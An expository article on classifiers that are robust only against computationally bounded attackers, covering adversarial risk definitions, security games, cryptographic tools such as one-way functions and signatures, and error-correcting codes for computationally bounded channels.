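# Classifiers That Are Robust Only Against Computationally Bounded Attackers

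## Adversarial examples that exist and adversarial examples that can be found

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "stop sign" to a photograph or "spam" to an email. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gives a wrong label. Researchers were already describing such attacks on spam filters in 2004. The subject grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found the same weakness in neural networks. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a change too small to see on a display can flip the label in a great many trained networks. Designers have proposed many defences since 2013, and better attacks have broken many of them.

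To escape this cycle, a defender needs to prove one of two statements. The stronger is that no adversarial example exists near a given input. The weaker is that adversarial examples may exist, but no attacker with realistic computing power can find them. Most of the theory of robust classification concerns whether adversarial examples exist, while most of modern cryptography has very successfully relied on limits to what attackers can find.

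### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget makes "slightly" precise by setting the largest change the attacker may make. When inputs are strings of bits, the usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 are at distance 2. For images, researchers more often limit either the change to each colour value or the Euclidean length of the whole change. Under the first kind of limit, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Theorists sometimes leave the measure open. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), for example, uses a map that assigns to each input the set of changed versions the attacker may submit. Some limit is necessary because an attacker without one could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and then the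 label ought to change.

### Existence and search

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, write the quantity that a robust classifier should keep small as

P( there exists z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε and h(X + z) ≠ f(X + z) ),

where X is a random input, h is the classifier, f gives the true label and ε is the budget. The formula contains no attacker, only the words "there exists". It therefore describes an unbounded attacker, one who respects the budget but has unlimited computation and so finds any adversarial example that exists. To describe a weaker attacker, replace "there exists z" with "the algorithm A outputs z", and ask for the worst case over all algorithms A of some class. The resulting probability is the adversarial risk against that class of attackers. A classifier has computational robustness if its adversarial risk is low against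 every efficient attacker, whatever an unbounded one could do. A proved gap between the two risks is a separation.

A large search space does not by itself make adversarial examples hard to find. An input of 1,000 bits has more than 10²³ neighbours within 10 flips, too many to try one by one, but attacks on neural networks don't need to. They follow the slope of the classifier's score towards the wrong label, which is why, as Brau and colleagues note, adversarial perturbations take little computation to find although they rarely occur by chance.

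A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial examples exist. *LiST* (2026) describes two bounds on true robust accuracy: accuracy under known attacks is an upper bound, since the attacks may miss some adversarial examples, and the accuracy that a proof guarantees is a lower bound. Neither bound measures computational robustness, which is a claim about all efficient algorithms, including those that nobody has written yet.

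A toy example shows that adversarial examples can exist for every input and still be infeasible to find. It starts with a classifier that an attacker cannot fool by flipping up to 256 bits of an input. The last 256 bits of every input are padding that has no bearing on the true label. Let f be a one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute and hard to invert. The designer picks a random 256-bit string s, writes y = f(s) into the classifier's code and discards s. The designer then adds a rule that makes the classifier output the wrong label if f maps the padding to y. Every input now has an adversarial example within 256 flips, which anyone who knew s could make by overwriting the padding with it. But finding one means inverting f, so an unbounded attacker always succeeds and an efficient attacker almost never does, even after reading all the code.

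The example is contrived, because the defender could delete the rule and be robust against everyone. It shows that a separation is possible, but leaves open whether computational hardness can ever give a defender a worthwhile benefit. The rule is also dangerous, because someone who kept s could change any label at will. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 how to plant an undetectable backdoor of this general kind. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) takes their result as its starting point.

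Whether an attacker can find an adversarial example can also depend on his access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the whole model, including its parameters, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs. This difference can be large for an efficient attacker, but it disappears for an unbounded attacker with unlimited queries, since he can query every point within the perturbation budget. Cryptographers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except the key, which corresponds to white-box access to everything but one short secret.

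### Why certified defences allow for an unbounded attacker

A certified defence returns a label and a radius within which that label provably cannot change. A common method uses a Lipschitz constant K, which bounds how fast the classifier's score can change as the input moves. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) explains that if the sign of a score f(x) decides between two classes, no input within distance |f(x)|/K of x can receive the other label. For example, if the score is 0.6 and K = 1, the label cannot change within distance 0.6 of x. This guarantee covers every point within the radius, so it does not depend on how an attacker searches for adversarial examples. The reason for assuming an unbounded attacker is that the certificate then needs no unproved assumption about computation, and no future attack can overturn it.

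The main drawback of certification is lower accuracy. Checking every point exactly is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method is efficient in all cases, and practical certificates rely on looser bounds and on networks trained to suit them. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives an unusually direct comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. It uses a network trained on adversarial examples as the teacher for a certifiable network of the same architecture. At a budget of 2/255, the teacher classified 88.67% of clean images correctly and 72.41% under a strong standard attack, but its certified accuracy was about zero; the verifier could not reach a result on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student reached 79.21% on clean images and 68.39% under attack,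 with 65.08% certified. At 8/255, clean accuracy was 73.55% for the teacher and 53.69% for the student.

On ImageNet, a much harder dataset, the best model from Hu and colleagues has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. A version trained for radius 1 has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Certificates based on random noise can do better, though they hold only with high probability. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 72.3% clean accuracy and 32.7% certified accuracy at radius 1.5. The best ordinary ImageNet model in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) scores 91.0%.

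The whole gap shouldn't be attributed to certification. Bunzel also found that 186 adversarially trained models, which have no certificates, trail the best ordinary model by 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. Some of the loss therefore seems to come with any kind of robust training. The teacher's 72.41% is evidence only that one set of attacks failed, not that the teacher is computationally robust.

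Robustness against an unbounded attacker can reduce accuracy, and for some kinds of data it is impossible. If a classifier errs on 1% of uniformly random 10,000-bit strings, a standard concentration-of-measure inequality implies that at least 99% of all strings are within 304 bit flips of a misclassified one, a change to about 3% of the bits. Training can avoid this only by reducing the error. It is unclear whether photographs or speech behave the same way, because nobody has a precise description of their distribution.

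### The precedent of the short key

Cryptographers faced a similar impossibility in 1949, when Claude Shannon proved that perfect secrecy, which holds even against a computationally unbounded attacker, requires a key at least as long as the message. To see why, suppose that Ana and Ben share a secret key of 128 random bits and Ana sends Ben a message of a million bits. An unbounded eavesdropper can decrypt it under each of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys. This leaves at most 2¹²⁸ candidates out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, and almost certainly only one candidate reads like sensible text.

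But this search would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion keys per second. So Ana uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches the 128 bits into a million bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones. She then flips each bit of her message where the stretched key has a 1. A successful attack on this system exists and is easy to describe, but the system is secure, provided the generator is as good as cryptographers believe, because nobody can carry the attack out.

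Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, asked whether the same approach could work for classifiers, using computational hardness "for the benefit of adversarially robust learning" by making successful attacks computationally infeasible. They described two possibilities. Either attackers with limited computation can find nearly every adversarial example that exists, or they can't and a defender can make use of that. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had provided some evidence for the first possibility by showing that when the parts of an input are statistically independent, a polynomial-time attacker can find adversarial examples while changing only a vanishing fraction of the parts. Garg and colleagues showed that the second possibility can hold for other data by building a learning task out of digital signatures. They left open whether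 it holds for natural tasks such as image classification.

Their question is about computational hardness that hurts the attacker. It is easy to confuse with the question that Bubeck and colleagues asked, as did Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, which is whether hardness can hurt the defender by making robust classifiers hard to compute or learn.

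### Tools from cryptography and coding

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is bounded by some fixed power of the input length n. For n = 1,000, an algorithm with n² steps takes a million steps, while one with 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰¹. An efficient attacker is limited to polynomial time or to polynomial-size circuits, which are networks of logic gates that grow polynomially with n and may have a different design for each input length. The definition is crude, since n¹⁰⁰ is also a polynomial, but it is convenient because combining efficient procedures produces another efficient procedure.

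A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial as n grows. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, and an attacker with that chance of success per attempt still has only a negligible chance after polynomially many attempts. A probability of 1/n³ isn't negligible, because the attacker can expect a success after n³ attempts, which is still polynomial. Guarantees of this type describe what happens as n grows and don't bound the attacker's success at any particular value of n. A guarantee in terms of actual running time, number of queries and success probability is called concrete security.

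One-way functions make the toy classifier's assumption precise. A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm computes it and, for every polynomial-time algorithm A and a random n-bit input x, the probability that f(A(f(x))) = f(x) is negligible. A succeeds if it finds any input with the same output as x. The usual candidate is multiplication of two large random primes, because the product is easy to compute but apparently hard to factor. The definition requires average-case hardness, on instances that an efficient sampler draws at random. NP-hardness gives worst-case hardness, which means only that some instances are hard. For example, finding a factor of a random whole number is often trivial because half of all whole numbers are even, so one has to draw products of large primes to get hard instances. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that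 P ≠ NP.

A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message. The signer generates a secret signing key and a public verification key, uses the signing key to make a tag, or signature, for the message, and publishes the tag. To sign a single bit once, the signer can choose two random secret strings r₀ and r₁ and publish f(r₀) and f(r₁) for a one-way function f. The signer then reveals r₀ to sign 0 or r₁ to sign 1, and anyone can apply f and compare. A forger who has seen r₀ and wants to sign 1 must find an input that f maps to f(r₁), which is the inversion problem. Longer messages need one pair of strings per bit. This is a one-time signature, which is all that Garg and colleagues need. Its guarantee is that an efficient attacker who sees the verification key and a valid signature on one message of his choice has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on another message.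 An unbounded attacker can forge a signature by trying all possible tags.

In public-key encryption, everyone may know the key that encrypts, but only the recipient holds the key that decrypts. A toy version of RSA has the public numbers 33 and 3. To encrypt 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and keeps the remainder on division by 33, which is 31. The recipient, whose private number is 7, computes 31⁷ and divides by 33, which leaves the remainder 4. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the 7, so real versions use primes hundreds of digits long. They also mix in fresh randomness, because otherwise an eavesdropper could encrypt likely messages and compare the results with the one that was sent. Signatures require only that some one-way function exists, whereas constructions of public-key encryption start from more specific assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring.

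Error-correcting codes come from communication engineering and involve no hardness assumption. An encoder adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some bits have flipped. For example, repeating every bit five times turns 1011 into 11111 00000 11111 11111. The rate, message length divided by codeword length, is 4/20 = 1/5. The distance, the smallest number of positions in which two distinct codewords differ, is 5. By choosing the nearest codeword, a decoder for a code with distance d can correct up to ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ flips in any positions, which is 2 in this example.

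The repetition code does reasonably well against random noise, because the flips spread out. But an attacker can put three flips in the same block and change the bit it encodes. The code is therefore sure to correct only 2 flips in 20 bits for this message, and 2 in 5,000 for a message of 1,000 bits. Better codes have a fixed rate and can correct flips in a fixed fraction of the codeword's bits, wherever the flips fall and however long the message is. To make the decoder output a different message, even one that differs in a single bit, an attacker then has to change a constant fraction of the codeword, and unlimited computation doesn't reduce that fraction.

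## The security game that defines robustness against efficient attackers

Cryptographers usually state a security guarantee as a game between a challenger, who runs the system honestly, and an attacker, who tries to break it. The rules fix what the attacker sees and what counts as a win. The system is secure if no efficient attacker wins noticeably more often than some baseline. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, describes two common baselines. An attacker who must tell which of two messages was encrypted can win half the time by guessing, so his success rate may exceed 1/2 only by a negligible amount. An attacker who must produce something specific, such as a forged signature, should have only a negligible chance of success. Garg and colleagues defined a game of this kind for classifiers, in which the baseline is normally the classifier's ordinary error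 rate.

### The moves and the winning conditions

Let D be the distribution of labelled inputs, L a learning algorithm and b the perturbation budget in bit flips. The game has three steps.

1. The challenger draws m labelled examples from D and runs L on them, which produces a classifier h.
2. The challenger draws one more example (x, y) from D and gives the attacker both the input x and its label y.
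3. The attacker may submit any inputs he likes to h and read the answers, and may draw fresh examples from D. He then returns an input x′.

The classifier may output a rejection symbol ⊥ instead of a label when it detects possible tampering. If the attacker returns x unchanged, he wins if h(x) ≠ y. If he changes x to x′, he wins only if x′ differs from x in at most b bits and h(x′) is neither y nor ⊥.

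The attacker doesn't choose x, though someone attacking a deployed system often could. The attacker also doesn't see the training examples, only fresh ones from the same source. When the game is used to study one fixed classifier instead of a learning algorithm, the challenger skips the first step.

The attacker has black-box access to h by default, but the rules are easy to change. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, separate what an attacker can use (the classifier, the true labelling, the distribution) from how he can access it. Garg and colleagues allow for a white-box version and for attackers who can alter only part of an image. Other games, such as that in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), let the attacker send inputs of his own instead of slightly changing a given one.

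### Why an unchanged input has its own rule

The separate rule for x′ = x is needed only because the classifier may reject. Suppose a classifier rejects 10% of untampered inputs, labels the rest correctly, and never gives a wrong label to a changed input. Its ordinary error rate is 10%, because rejecting an untampered input counts as an error. If the three conditions for changed inputs applied to every input, the attacker could never win. The classifier would seem to do better under attack than without one, and a classifier that rejected everything would have a perfect score. Under the actual rule, the attacker returns the rejected 10% unchanged and wins on them, so risk under attack can't fall below ordinary risk. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) uses the same convention for the same reason.

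The rule still doesn't penalize the classifier for rejecting a changed input, however small the change, so in the game of Garg and colleagues an attacker can't win just by stopping the classifier from answering. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that a self-driving car may need a human to step in if it rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign. They examined a published defence on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, at a budget of 0.4 per pixel. It had 75.50% robust accuracy when rejections of changed inputs were not penalized, but for 99.30% of the test images it rejected some change of 0.02 or less. They propose penalizing rejections, with a penalty that never rises as the change gets larger.

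Tramèr also showed that the option to reject can help against an unbounded attacker by at most about a factor of two in the budget. Any classifier that may reject and is robust up to distance ε can be converted into one that always answers and is robust up to ε/2. When the original classifier rejects an input x̂, the new one searches for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that the original accepts, and outputs the label the original gives it. If x̂ is within ε/2 of a clean input x, the search will succeed because the original accepts x. Any input it finds is within ε of x, so its label is correct.

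The search is far too slow in practice. It also fails if the original classifier is only computationally robust. An exhaustive search can find an adversarial example that no efficient attacker would have found, and the new classifier would then output that example's wrong label. Tramèr's result therefore doesn't limit how well rejection can work against efficient attackers.

### Adversarial risk and computational robustness

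For a class 𝒜 of attackers, Garg and colleagues define the adversarial risk of a learning algorithm L as

AdvRisk_𝒜(L) = sup { Pr[A wins] : A ∈ 𝒜 }.

The supremum is the smallest upper bound on the success probability of attackers in 𝒜. The probability is taken over the training examples, the test example and any random choices by the learner or the attacker. If 𝒜 contains only the trivial attacker that always returns x, the formula gives the ordinary error rate. If 𝒜 contains every attacker with budget b, it gives the risk against an unbounded attacker, AdvRisk_b(L). If those attackers must also be circuits with at most s gates, it gives AdvRisk_{b,s}(L).

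L is computationally robust with risk at most R if for every polynomial s(n) there is a negligible function negl(n) such that

AdvRisk_{b,s}(L) ≤ R(n) + negl(n).

Some copies of the paper are missing the plus sign, which makes the right-hand side look like a product. A product would require the risk itself to be negligible and so exclude any classifier with an ordinary error rate, such as 5%.

The negligible function may depend on s. Attackers with n³ gates may do better than attackers with n² gates at any given input length, as long as the advantage of both over R vanishes quickly as n grows. Otherwise the definition would be too strict at small n, where a polynomial can exceed an exponential. For example, n¹⁰ is larger than 2ⁿ for every n from 2 to 58, so an attacker with n¹⁰ steps could try every key of up to roughly 58 bits. Garg and colleagues also regard as valid a concrete version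 of the definition, which fixes the input length and the circuit size s, drops the negligible term and requires AdvRisk_{b,s}(L) ≤ R.

### A small instance with exact numbers

A smaller version of the earlier padding example shows that the two risks can differ. It limits the attacker's queries instead of his running time, so we can calculate every number without assuming that any problem is hard.

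Each input is a random bit repeated 41 times, followed by 20 random padding bits. The label is the repeated bit with probability 95% and the opposite bit otherwise. The learner draws a secret 20-bit string s and outputs a classifier that takes a majority vote over the 41 copies, but gives the opposite answer if the padding equals s. The attacker can flip at most 20 bits, which is too few to overturn the vote. He wins on the 5% of inputs labeled with the opposite bit by returning them unchanged. To win on the rest, he has to change the padding to s.

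An unbounded attacker can find s by trying all 2²⁰ (about a million) strings. He can then use it whenever the original padding differs from s in at most b places, which for b = 10 has probability 0.588. The classifier's risk against him is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.588, or about 61%. An attacker with 1,000 queries can test 1,000 strings and submit one more as a guess, so he finds s with probability at most 1,001/2²⁰, or about 0.1%.

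| Budget (flips) | Risk, unbounded attacker | Risk, attacker with 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.0% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 60.9% | 5.1% |
| 15 | 99.4% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 100% | 5.1% |

With n padding bits and q queries, the risk under the limited attacker is at most 0.05 + (q + 1)/2ⁿ. If q is polynomial in n, this has the form R + negl(n). Twenty bits would be too few in practice, since a computer can make a million queries quickly. With 128 bits, a trillion queries would find s with probability about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

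The learner has to draw s during the game. If s were fixed in advance, some small circuit would have s built into it, and the supremum includes that circuit even if nobody knows how to find it. Similarly, an attacker limited only in circuit size does as well with black-box access to a fixed classifier of polynomial size as with white-box access, because some circuit in his class contains the classifier's code. The type of access matters in this definition when training involves random choices, since a white-box attacker could read s. To prevent this, the learner can store f(s) instead of s, where f is a one-way function, as in the earlier example.

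### Three meanings of "wrong"

Garg and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from y, the label of the original input. If c(x) is the true label of x, their condition is h(x′) ≠ c(x). Diochnos and colleagues prefer h(x′) ≠ c(x′), which compares the answer with the true label of the changed input. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, count an error only if the change preserves the true label and the classifier gets it wrong. All three conditions are equivalent if no change within the budget can alter the true label.

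They differ when the true label is the parity of the input, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose inputs are uniformly random and the attacker may flip one bit. Any flip changes the true label. The table gives the risk of a perfect classifier and of one that always outputs 0.

| An answer on x′ is wrong if it differs from | Perfect classifier | Always outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|
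| the original label | 1 | 1/2 |
| the true label of x′ | 0 | 1 |
| both, with the true label unchanged | 0 | 1/2 |

By the first measure, the perfect classifier is the worse of the two. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) use parity to make this point in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, and they prefer the second measure. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) adds that when the budget covers the whole input space, a constant function minimises the first measure and the true function minimises the second. In the third row, half of all inputs count as errors for the constant classifier because it misclassifies them before any attack. Suggala and colleagues subtract such ordinary errors, which would reduce the 1/2 to 0.

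Comparing with the original label can also make a classifier look too robust. Suppose the true label is 1 exactly when five particular bits are all 1, but a classifier has learned a rule that requires those five and 15 others to be 1. On uniformly random inputs it errs about 3% of the time. By the formulas of Diochnos and colleagues, an attacker needs a budget of 20 flips to win on every input if the classifier's output is compared with the original label, but at most 6 if it is compared with the true label of the changed input.

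The original label is much more practical to use because the challenger already knows it. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses it because changed inputs usually come without labels. For photographs and small budgets, the choice of label seldom matters, since a person would give both versions the same label. It can matter at larger budgets. Suggala and colleagues show digits and small photographs whose true label changes when an attacker alters 4.5% of the pixels.

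### How an attacker can prove a break

Testing cannot confirm that a classifier is computationally robust, but an attacker who breaks its robustness can prove it. Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) argued that cryptographers should judge an assumption partly by how easily someone could show that it is false, if it is. Garg and colleagues point out that their game allows such a demonstration if the learning algorithm and the sampler for D both run in polynomial time. The challenger can then play the game efficiently, and can check a win just by counting the changed bits, running h on x′ and comparing the output with y.

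For example, suppose a defender claims a risk of at most 5% and an attacker claims to win 8% of the time. They play 1,000 independent rounds. If the defender is right, the attacker should win at most about 50 rounds, and has less than a one in ten thousand chance of winning 80 or more. They have to train a new classifier for each round, which would take a lot of computation for a large network, but if the claim is about one fixed classifier, they can reuse it.

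*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) uses this procedure to test whether AI agents can break cryptographic algorithms. The agent attacks from one isolated container while a challenger in another holds the keys and answers only the queries the game permits. To confirm a break, the benchmark reruns the agent's attack script in fresh sessions with new secrets.

Naor distinguished three grades of falsifiability. In the two stronger grades, the designer publishes a fixed challenge that anyone may try to solve; the two differ in how long checking a solution may take. An assumption is only "somewhat falsifiable" if the checker may have to run the attacker's program. Naor put the usual security of signature schemes in this weakest grade because the attacker chooses queries during the attack, so they cannot be built into a fixed challenge. The black-box game for classifiers seems to belong in the same grade.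 With white-box access, a defender could reach a stronger grade by publishing the classifier with a long list of labelled inputs and inviting people to fool it on a larger share of them than claimed. Later cryptographers often use a looser definition, which *Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions* states as a game whose challenger is efficient and can efficiently decide who won. The classifier game meets this definition under the conditions that Garg and colleagues give.

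Falsifiability can fail if the challenger can't tell who won. This may happen if "wrong" means different from the true label of x′, because the challenger must then compute c(x′), and for some tasks no efficient program can. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) describes the same difficulty in a game where a challenger sets mathematical problems that may have no solution. Falsifiability can also fail if the challenger can't draw fresh examples efficiently, although Garg and colleagues note that a large enough pool of independently collected data can replace a sampler. Naor identified a different obstacle for assumptions that say every attacker has a corresponding program with some property. Even someone who has found an attacker with no such program can't easily show that none exists.

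Winning the game also doesn't prove that the attacker was efficient. Naor's challenges don't measure running time, so someone with far more computing power than the designer allowed for could win by brute force without contradicting the formal claim. In the 20-bit instance, an attacker who makes a million queries wins almost every round at a budget of 15, which doesn't refute the bound for attackers who make 1,000.

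## Error correction and data streams: tasks where bounding the attacker already helps

A decoder for an error-correcting code has much the same job as a robust classifier. It should output the right message even when someone has changed a limited number of symbols in the codeword. Coding theorists call whoever makes the changes the channel, and their worst-case analyses have usually allowed it unlimited computation. *A new approach to information theory* (Lipton, 1994) limits the channel to feasible computation and shows that codes that are good only on average then also work in the worst case.

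*Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (Guruswami and Smith, 2018) summarizes Lipton's scheme, in which the sender and receiver use a shared secret to shuffle the symbols of the codeword and mask them with a random offset. An attacker who doesn't know the shuffle can put three flips into the same block of a repetition code only by luck, so the attack does no more damage than random noise. A truly random shuffle and mask would need a secret longer than the message, so the sender and receiver stretch a short secret with a pseudorandom generator.

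This is the trick that Ana and Ben used to encrypt a long message with a short key, and it has the same limitation. In *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise* (2005), Micali, Peikert and colleagues pointed out that such schemes also work against an unbounded attacker if the parties share enough secret randomness. So computational hardness shortens the secret but doesn't replace it. In *Strong Codes For Weak Channels* (2010), Lipton agreed that getting rid of the secret mattered a great deal.

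### What an unbounded attacker can always do

A code that turns 6 symbols into 10 has rate R = 0.6. If the symbols come from an alphabet of any size q, there are q⁶ codewords but only q⁵ ways to fill the first five positions, so two codewords must agree on those positions and differ in at most the other five. An attacker who may change five symbols can turn one of these codewords into the other, and no decoder can detect the change. An attacker who may change three can turn either codeword into the same word, so the decoder must be wrong for one of the two messages. The code can therefore detect at most 4 errors and correct at most 2.

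The Singleton bound generalizes this argument. A code of rate R can detect at most a fraction 1 − R of errors and uniquely correct at most (1 − R)/2. Efficient codes reach both limits if the alphabet is large enough.

The limit is lower for bits. Among any 2n + 1 strings of n bits, two differ in fewer than n/2 positions, so an attacker can find a word about n/4 flips from both. So no code can guarantee unique decoding when an unbounded attacker flips more than a quarter of the bits, unless its codewords are exponentially longer than its messages. Guruswami and Smith note that the achievable rate against worst-case errors falls to zero when a quarter of the bits are flipped, while the best codes for random flips still have a rate of about 0.19 at that noise level.

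Bounding the attacker's computation doesn't help unless the sender uses some randomness. These attacks require finding two codewords that are close together, which might be hard. But if the code is fixed and deterministic, some small circuit has a bad message and a bad error pattern built into it, just as some small circuit contained the string s in the 20-bit example.

### Signing before encoding

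Micali and colleagues eliminated the shared secret by combining signatures with list decoding. A list decoder returns every message whose codeword lies within a given distance of the received word. Suppose a sender repeats each of two bits three times, so that 00 becomes 000000 and 10 becomes 111000. If the sender transmits 000000 and an attacker flips the first two bits, the receiver gets 110000. The nearest codeword is 111000, so an ordinary decoder outputs 10 instead of 00. A list decoder with radius 2 returns both messages, and the receiver then needs a way to choose between them.

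In the scheme of Micali and colleagues, the sender holds a signing key. The receiver has only the public verification key, which the attacker may also know.

1. The sender attaches the current value t of a counter to the message m and signs the pair, which gives a signature σ.
2. He encodes m, t and σ together with a list-decodable code, sends the result and increases the counter by one.
3. The receiver list-decodes the word that arrives.
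4. He discards every candidate whose signature is invalid.
5. From the remaining candidates, he outputs the message with the largest counter.

If the attacker stays within his budget, the true message is on the list with a valid signature. The receiver can decode incorrectly only if another candidate has a valid signature and either a larger counter or the same counter with a different message. The sender has never signed such a pair, so the attacker must have forged a signature. The proof is therefore a reduction that turns any efficient attacker who often causes wrong decoding into an efficient forger. The counter is needed because the attacker may be able to get an old codeword, with its genuine signature, onto the list.

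The signature has to be in the same codeword as the message, since the attacker can corrupt signatures too. Micali and colleagues found that encoding the two separately brings no improvement. In a block that carries 10,000 symbols of information, the signature and counter take up 100 each, and their share shrinks as blocks grow.

For bits, the scheme corrects any fraction of errors below 1/2, compared with 1/4 against an unbounded attacker. This is the best possible error fraction, because no decoder can correct errors in half the bits. But correcting close to half the bits requires a low rate. With the best codes that Micali and colleagues cite, correcting a fraction 1/2 − γ gives a rate proportional to γ⁴, so halving γ divides the rate by 16. For large alphabets, the scheme corrects a fraction 1 − √R, where R is the rate. At rate 0.1 this is 68% of the symbols, while the Singleton bound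 allows at most 45% against an unbounded attacker.

Micali and colleagues also showed why their setting needs the counter, the signing key and the limit on computation. Without each of them, a different attack works:

- If neither party keeps any state, the attacker records the codeword of one message, waits for the sender to send another, and delivers a word halfway between the two. The receiver can't tell which message is the current one, even if both parties have secret keys.
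- If the sender has no secret, the attacker encodes a second message himself, using the sender's current counter, and again delivers a word halfway between.
- If the attacker is unbounded and the receiver has only public information and no memory, the attacker tries every word within his budget until he finds one that the receiver decodes wrongly.

Under any of these attacks, the limit returns to 1/4 for bits, and no code can correct more than 1/2 for larger alphabets. The scheme also assumes that the attacker cannot drop or reorder messages. If he can, the receiver has to keep state as well.

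### Replacing the signature with a hash

Keys and counters are inconvenient in practice. *Detecting and Correcting Computationally Bounded Errors* (Silbak and Wichs, 2025) shows how to avoid both by using a collision-resistant hash function, which compresses a long message m to a short string h_r(m) using a public random seed r. Because the output is shorter than the input, some pairs of messages must have the same hash. These pairs are called collisions, and the security assumption is that no efficient algorithm can find one. Collisions are therefore like the adversarial examples of a computationally robust classifier.

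The simplest version only detects errors. The sender cuts the message into pieces m₁, …, mₙ and sends the symbols

(m₁, r, h_r(m)), (m₂, r, h_r(m)), …, (mₙ, r, h_r(m)).

The decoder rejects unless every symbol contains the same seed and hash, and the hash matches the reassembled message. If the attacker leaves even one symbol unchanged, that symbol still contains the original seed and hash, so the decoder accepts a different message only if it has the same hash as the original. The attacker must therefore change every symbol or find a collision. With a 256-bit seed, a 256-bit hash and 9,728 message bits per symbol, the rate is 0.95.

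To correct errors, the sender encodes the message with a list-decodable code. He encodes the seed and hash separately, with a very low-rate code that tolerates errors in nearly half of its symbols. Each transmitted symbol contains one piece of each codeword, so the attacker can't concentrate all his errors on the hash. The decoder recovers the seed and hash, list-decodes the message and outputs the candidate whose hash matches. This works for any error fraction ρ below 1/2, at a rate of about 1 − ρ.

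The hash replaces the signature, although anyone can compute a hash. This is enough when the attacker changes fewer than half of the symbols, because the decoder can still recover the sender's hash. An attacker who could change half of the symbols could overwrite half of the codeword with a valid encoding of another message, and the decoder couldn't tell which half was the sender's. Signatures and counters prevent that attack, which is how Micali and colleagues can correct 68% of errors. The rate can't exceed 1 − ρ in any case, because an attacker could erase a fraction ρ of the codeword and the information in it.

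As an example, the table shows how many wrong symbols the best codes can handle when codewords of 1,000 symbols carry 600 symbols' worth of message.

| Task at rate 0.6 | Unbounded attacker | Efficient attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Detect errors | 400 | nearly 1,000 |
| Correct errors | 200 | nearly 400 |

The construction gives a rate of 1 − ρ − ε, where the designer can make ε as small as he likes. With ε = 0.01, it corrects 390 errors. Much of this gain comes from progress in list decoding. With the codes available in 2005, the signature scheme could correct errors in a fraction 1 − √0.6 of the symbols at a rate of 0.6, or about 225 symbols. Since the scheme can use any list-decodable code, it would also correct nearly 400 errors with the newer codes.

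The alphabet can be impractically large. Its size doesn't grow with the length of the message, but the bound on the number of bits per symbol in the list-decodable code grows faster than 1/ε⁴. Changing one bit of a symbol also counts as one error, the same as changing all its bits. The guarantee of correcting 390 errors therefore doesn't cover 400 flipped bits if each flip falls in a different symbol.

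### Why beating the Singleton bound requires cryptography

Silbak and Wichs also proved that codes of this kind can't exist without hardness assumptions. Suppose a code with the rate and length of the example can detect 500 errors, which is more than the Singleton bound allows. The messages carry 600 symbols' worth of information, so a function that maps each message to the first 500 symbols of its codeword must have collisions. Two colliding messages have codewords that agree in the first 500 positions and so differ in at most 500. Anyone who found such a pair could replace one codeword with the other undetected. If the code is secure, no efficient algorithm can find a pair, so the function is a collision-resistant hash.

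A code that corrects 250 errors must likewise make it infeasible to find two codewords within distance 500, because an attacker who found such a pair could deliver a word halfway between them.

This argument covers codes whose random seed is public before the attacker chooses the message. If the sender draws fresh randomness after the attacker has chosen, a one-way function is both necessary and sufficient. Without one-way functions, an attacker could take part of a codeword, efficiently sample another message and random seed that produce the same part, and swap the codewords. In both cases, if the code works, the assumption used to build it must be true. An unconditional proof that such a code beats the Singleton bound would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

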